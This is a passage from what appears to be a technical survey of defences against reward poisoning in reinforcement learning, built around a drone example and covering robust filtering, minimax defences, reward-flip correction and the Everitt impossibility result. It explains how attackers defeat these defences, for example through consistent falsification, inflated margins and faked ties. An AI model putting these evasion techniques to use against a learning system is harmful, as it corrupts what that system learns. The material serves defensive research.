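For the drone, the error must stay below 0.5. If GPS noise gives the honest rewards a standard deviation of 0.1, then with C ≈ 100 and unlimited data, the corruption term for BR-Async-Q is 100 × 0.1 × √ε/(1−0.9) = 100√ε. This term is below 0.5 only if fewer than one reward in 40,000 is false.

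The guarantee is even weaker in the first simulated environment. With honest rewards of variance 5 and 1% corruption, the corruption term in the proof for Robust Async-Q is at least 18,600, although no true Q-value exceeds 33. Without the factor for rare visits, the term would still be about 75. Maity and Mitra's rates are near-optimal, as they claim, in how the error depends on ε. But the constant in the upper bound is about 400 times the one in the lower bound, and at practical levels of corruption that factor determines whether the bound guarantees anything about the policy.

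The learner also has to choose ε before it starts. If it assumes too high a value, the guarantee still holds with that value in place of the true one, but the filter clips more of the uncorrupted rewards. If it assumes too low a value, corrupted rewards can determine the cut-offs, as in the example with 20 rewards.

The assumption about who chooses which rewards are corrupted is even more important. In the 2025 and 2026 papers, the attacker can act only at random steps and chooses only what reward to report. In the environment with 250 state-action pairs, each pair accounts for 0.4% of the steps if the learner visits them equally often, so an attacker who could choose any 1% of the steps could falsify every reward for two pairs. The 2024 model lets the attacker choose when to act, but every pair gets a new reward at every iteration, so at least a fraction 1−ε of each pair's rewards remain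 true.

Real attackers may well be able to choose which rewards to corrupt, as in the attacks by Xu and colleagues on deep learners. The same strategy against a tabular learner could leave a filter with mostly false rewards for the actions the attacker wants to punish.

Filtering fails when the falsification is consistent. If the attacker always reports 0.47 for holding near the destination, every stored reward for that state-action pair is 0.47, and so is their trimmed mean. The estimate passes the threshold because 0.47 is a plausible reward. A longer history or a better estimator can't recover the true reward, because it isn't in the records. The drone learns to fly back and forth across its destination, just as it would without the filter. After that, it holds near the destination only when it explores, so false rewards can be a small share of the whole run even though every reward stored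 for that pair is false.

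## Defences that reason about the attacker or protect the reward channel

When every stored reward for an action is false, the defender needs information from outside the stored data, such as some knowledge of how the attacker chose the false rewards or a separate measurement of the true ones.

### Working back from the cheapest attack

Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, consider an attacker who makes the smallest change that teaches the target policy. Their defender knows the transition probabilities and the whole table of reported rewards $\hat R$, but not the true table R. It takes three steps:

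1. Find the best policy under $\hat R$. If the attack worked as planned, this is the target policy.
2. Work out every true table for which $\hat R$ would have been the attacker's cheapest choice.
3. Choose the policy whose worst true score across those tables is highest.

In symbols, the defender solves

$$\max_\pi\ \min_R\ \rho(\pi,R)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat R=\text{attack}(R,m).$$

Here ρ(π,R) is the expected discounted reward of policy π under reward table R, multiplied by 1−γ. The attack returns the reward table closest to R, in Frobenius distance, under which the target policy's ρ is at least m higher than that of every other policy.

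Their smallest example has one state. Three of its actions have true rewards of 10, 3 and 9, and the attacker wants the learner to take the second, with a margin of 1. To achieve this with the smallest change, the attacker reports rewards of 7, 8 and 7, adding 5 to the target action and subtracting 3 and 2 from the other two. These changes must sum to zero, because otherwise the attacker could shift all three reported rewards equally, bringing them closer to the true ones while keeping the same margin.

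The defender sees only 7, 8 and 7, but can infer that the true rewards have the form 7 + x, 8 − x − y and 7 + y, where x and y are at least zero. A policy that takes the three actions with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ therefore has a true expected reward of

$$7p_1+8p_2+7p_3+x\,(p_1-p_2)+y\,(p_3-p_2).$$

If p₂ is larger than p₁ or p₃, a large enough x or y makes this arbitrarily low. The defender therefore can't take the target action more often than either of the other two, and its best policy is to take each action a third of the time. That earns 7.33 under both the reported and the true rewards. Without the defence, the learner would have earned 3, and the best action is worth 10.

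With several states, a similar condition applies to where the policy spends its time. Let ψ be the table of discounted shares of time that a policy spends on each state-action pair. The possible true tables are

$$R=\hat R+\sum x_{s,a}\bigl(\psi^{\text{neighbour}}-\psi^{\text{target}}\bigr),\qquad x_{s,a}\ge 0,$$

where the sum covers the neighbours of the target policy that trail it by exactly m. The defender maximises the reported score over policies whose own ψ has a non-negative inner product with each bracket. This is a linear programme, and on a chain of 100 states it took 1.83 seconds to solve, compared with 0.13 seconds for the attack.

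The resulting policy's true score is never lower than its reported score, which the defender can calculate. In a four-state chain, the scores were:

| Policy | Under the true rewards | Under the reported rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Best honest policy | 0.34 | −0.03 |
| Target policy | −0.42 | 0.11 |
| Defence policy | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The same calculation helps the drone. Suppose it starts in either state with equal probability and the attacker reports 0.47 for holding near. The defence makes the drone hold there about 51% of the time. Its discounted true reward then averages 6.75, compared with 5 under the target policy and 10 under the best one. The guarantee doesn't formally cover this case, because changing one entry isn't the attack with the smallest Frobenius distance.

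A defender with a more accurate model of this attacker would do worse. Changing only the reward for holding near minimises the sum of absolute changes. A defender who knew that the attacker had minimised this sum would conclude that only that reward could be false, and that its true value was at least 0.47. In the worst case it is exactly 0.47, and the best policy is then to fly back and forth, as the attacker wants.

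If actions don't affect which state comes next, the defence roughly halves the loss that the attack causes, apart from a term that grows with the margin and the number of states. Banihashem and colleagues prove that no defence can guarantee a much larger reduction. If actions do affect the next state, a defended learner can lose more than an undefended one for some true rewards.

### When the attacker breaks the assumption

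The defender rarely knows the margin m, so it sets an upper limit for m. It then computes how far the apparently best policy leads its closest neighbour. If the lead is within the limit, the defender treats the table as poisoned. Otherwise, it trusts the table.

An attacker can exploit this by using a larger margin. In the three-action example, a margin of 3 produces reports of 6.33, 9.33 and 6.33. A defender who allows for margins up to 2 accepts these reports as genuine and adopts the target action. The larger margin increases the size of the attack by only 26%, from 6.16 to 7.79 in Frobenius distance.

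Raising the limit leads to false alarms. If the rewards of 10, 3 and 9 are genuine, a suspicious defender still mixes the actions worth 10 and 9, and loses 0.5 on average. The defender can't tell from the reported table alone whether the rewards have been poisoned.

The defence also depends on exact ties, which an attacker can fake. If the example had a fourth action with a true reward of 0, the attacker could report rewards of 6.9, 8, 6.9 and 7. Only the fourth action would then trail the target by the smallest gap, so the defender would split its choices between those two and earn 1.5, half of what it would earn by always choosing the target. The decoy raises the attack's Frobenius distance to 9.4, which still matters little to an attacker limited only by the defender's suspicion.

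In the published version of the paper, Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2023) consider attackers that measure their changes differently. If the attacker minimises the largest single change, some reported tables allow no guarantee. If it minimises some other standard norm and the defender doesn't know which, finding the best worst-case policy is NP-hard. The defender can still use a cruder rule in that case. If it never takes the target action in any state, its true score is at least the reported one. In the three-action example, this rule picks an action worth 10 or 9, which is better than the optimal defence.

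In simulations on two small navigation tasks, the defence still improved on the target policy when the researchers added random noise to the rewards. Noise added after the attack did more harm than noise added before it, because the later noise broke the ties. Treating near-ties as ties helped, but lowered the score when there was no noise. A Q-learner would also face noise, since it would have to estimate both the reward table and the transition probabilities from samples.

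### Learning a defence over many rounds

In *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning*, Nika, Singla and Radanovic (2023) let the defender learn which margin to assume. The game lasts T rounds, each with its own true reward table. In each round, the attacker picks a margin and poisons the table. The defender picks an assumed margin, computes a policy, and observes that policy's true score. The attacker has an unlimited budget, sees what the defender did, and adapts.

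Their algorithm draws each assumed margin at random, giving more weight to those that have scored well. Its regret, measured against the best single margin in hindsight, is at most of order √(TD ln D) for D candidate margins. With 20 candidates and 10,000 rounds, that is about 770 ignoring constants, or less than 0.08 per round on a scale from 0 to 1. If the true rewards can change arbitrarily, no algorithm can improve on the √T growth, even with access to the true table after every round.

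A second algorithm does better if the true tables are independent draws from one distribution. It requires both the true table and the attacker's strategy to be revealed after each round. Its regret grows as log T against a fixed margin, and as T^¼ or T^⅓ against two kinds of adaptive attacker.

In a test with nine states and two actions, the defender chose among 20 margins rather than 512 deterministic policies. The first algorithm converged much faster than a learner that ignored the poisoned tables and tried out policies itself, which improved only late in a run of 10,000 rounds. Nika and colleagues also prove that a defender who ignores the reported table, or who doesn't know which of two attack methods is in use, can have regret proportional to T.

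Those proofs need true rewards that change from round to round. In ordinary Q-learning the rewards stay fixed, and a defender who saw the true table once could just use it. The proofs also require the defender to see its true score, which is a harder requirement because a victim of reward poisoning usually doesn't receive it. Low regret means only that the defender does nearly as well as it would have with the best margin, and even the best margin can fall far short of the honest policy.

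*Can In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes learning the defence during pretraining. It studies transformers that adapt to a new task from the experience in their input, without changing their weights. The training protocol aims to make these models cope with rewards that an attacker falsifies only at test time. There is still less work on defences than on attacks. The literature review in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites thirteen works on poisoning reinforcement learners and three on defending them.

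### Undoing random flips

Suppose the attacker, or a faulty sensor, turns one reward into another with fixed probabilities. Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, put these probabilities in a matrix C, whose entry in row j and column k is the chance that the true reward $R_j$ appears as $R_k$. The learner replaces each reported reward with the corresponding entry of

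$$\hat r = C^{-1}R,$$

where R is here the list of possible rewards. On average the replacement equals the true reward, so Q-learning converges to $Q^*$.

The drone's possible rewards are −3, 0 and 1. If interference turns 30% of its 1s into −3s, the mean reported reward for holding near the destination is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, which makes holding there look worse than staying far away. The correction leaves −3 and 0 unchanged and credits 2.71 for every reported 1, so the mean becomes 0.7 × 2.71 − 0.9 ≈ 1, the true reward. The correction also increases variance, and the bound on the data needed grows by a factor of 1/det(C)², which is about 2 here.

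With only two possible rewards, the replacement just rescales and shifts the reported one. In a task without an end, this corrects the Q-values but can't change which policy is best, provided fewer than half of the rewards flip in each direction.

The learner usually has to estimate C. For each state-action pair, it takes the most common reported reward as the true one, then counts how often the other values appear and pools these counts over all pairs. This works only if each pair's true reward doesn't vary. Wang and colleagues report average score improvements of 84.6% with 10% of rewards wrong and 80.8% with 30% wrong, in experiments with PPO on five Atari games.

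A strategic attacker can break the method by flipping rewards for one action only. Suppose 30% of the 1s for holding near become −3s, while advancing from far always earns its true reward of 1. If the learner has equal data on both, it estimates a flip rate of 15% and counts each reported 1 as 1.71. Holding near then averages 0.29 and advancing averages 1.71, so the drone flies back and forth. The most common reported reward for each action is still correct, so a learner with a table could have used it directly. That approach fails too if the attacker falsifies most of the rewards for one action. For example, if the attacker reports 0.47 every time, the learner takes 0.47 as the true reward.

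*The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (Chen, Zhu and Perrault, 2024) drops several earlier assumptions, including knowledge of the perturbation and access to clean rewards. Its learner estimates the whole distribution of rewards during training. It achieved or tied the highest return in 44 of 48 settings, compared with 11 for the best alternative. The learner still works only from reported rewards, so it can't distinguish a consistently false reward from a true one.

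### Why some corruption is impossible to learn away

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) prove in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* that this limit applies to every learner. Suppose the drone sees a reward of 1 near the destination and 0 far from it. These rewards may be true, or an attacker may have swapped them. The learner receives the same data in both cases, so it behaves the same way. If it spends 70 of 100 steps near the destination, it earns a true reward of 70 in the first case and 30 in the second. The two totals always add up to 100, so in at least one case it earns no more than 50, when a better policy could have earned 100.

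The proof of the general theorem uses the same mirror image. If any reward table and any corruption are possible, every learner's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible learner.

Limiting the number of corrupt states doesn't solve the problem. Suppose there are ten states with true rewards ranging from 0.1 to 1, at most two of them are corrupt, and the learner can move to any state and stay there. A learner that maximises observed reward, as Q-learning does in the limit, may settle in a state with a true reward of 0.1 when another offers 1. A Bayesian learner that knows some states are corrupt may do the same. Each state provides the only evidence about its own reward, so the learner has nothing to check an inflated reward against.

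Everitt and colleagues consider learners that can get information about a state's reward while in a different state, for example from a human supervisor's evaluations. Suppose there are two states, rewards are 0 or 1, and at most one state corrupts what the learner observes there. An ordinary learner that sees 0 in the first state and 1 in the second can't tell whether the true pair is (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1). If the learner can observe both rewards from each state and sees (0, 1) both times, the true pair must be (0, 1), since any other pair would require both states to be corrupt.

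In general, the learner can find every true reward if it can observe each one either from a place known to be safe or from more than 2q places, where q is the largest number of places that may be corrupt. With more than 2q places, a majority vote gives the true reward. In the proof, the learner wanders at random until it has made every observation. The time bound grows exponentially with the distance between states, so the proof does not show that learning is quick.

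The assumption fits a sensor that fails in particular places or a GPS spoofer with a short range. An attacker who controls the reports from everywhere can make them all give the same false information, and the impossibility result applies again.

### Tolerating a limited number of corrupted episodes

In 2019 Lykouris and co-authors studied exploration in episodic tasks under attack. Banihashem and colleagues summarise this line of work as assuming that the attacker can corrupt a limited number of episodes, in any way.

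The central technique comes from earlier work on bandits by Lykouris and others. Several copies of the learner run in parallel, and the slower copies learn from a smaller random share of the episodes. If the attacker corrupts 64 episodes, a copy that learns from one episode in 64 will learn from one corrupted episode on average. The slower copies can therefore correct the faster ones, and the learner doesn't need to know the amount of corruption in advance.

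Regret still grows with the total corruption C. Some growth is unavoidable because an attacker can make the first C episodes uninformative. BARBAR-RL's regret bound is √T + C², ignoring constants, where T is the number of episodes. Over a million episodes, a C of 30 adds 900 to an unavoidable regret of about 1,000, while a C of 1,000 makes the bound as large as the number of episodes. If the attacker falsifies a reward in every episode, C is proportional to T and the bound gives no useful guarantee.

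### Checking the rewards themselves

Cryptographic authentication lets a learner confirm that a reward came from the right device and that nobody altered it on the way. This would stop an attacker who tampers with the link between sensor and learner, but not the GPS spoofer, because the drone would compute and sign a reward based on false coordinates. The closest experimental evidence is that secure time stamps barely weakened Sarkar and colleagues' delay attacks.

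Redundant sensors have better theoretical support. Three sensors satisfy Everitt and colleagues' majority condition if at most one can give false readings, but the sensors have to fail separately. A counterfeit GPS signal would affect all three GPS receivers on one drone, but only one sensor in a set made up of a GPS receiver, a camera and a ground radar. The microcontroller's three copies of one Q-table had the same weakness as the three GPS receivers.

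*Multi-Environment Training Against Reward Poisoning Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bouhaddi and Adi, 2023) proposes training in several environments so that poisoned rewards have less influence. Averaging across environments dilutes a small falsification, but one environment can still dominate the average if its false rewards are large enough.

Spot checks compare a sample of reported rewards with verified ones. They correspond to the safe places in Everitt and colleagues' theorem, such as a laboratory where the designers have made sure the reward is correct. They may be practical for training on an untrusted simulator, a case Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues mention, if the developer can recompute some rewards on a trusted system.

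Which rewards the defender checks can matter more than how many. Suppose the drone has learned to fly back and forth and takes a random action 10% of the time, so it holds near the destination on 2.5% of its steps. A defender who checks a random 1% of all steps will examine the reward for holding there once every 4,000 steps on average, while one who tests each action in each state will examine it within four checks.

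The checks don't have to be very precise either, because a consistent attacker must change at least one reward by 0.263 or more to make the drone fly back and forth. If each check has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, averaging four checks for each of the drone's four state-action pairs reduces the standard deviation to 0.05, about a fifth of that minimum. Sixteen checks would therefore probably detect an attack that filtering cannot.
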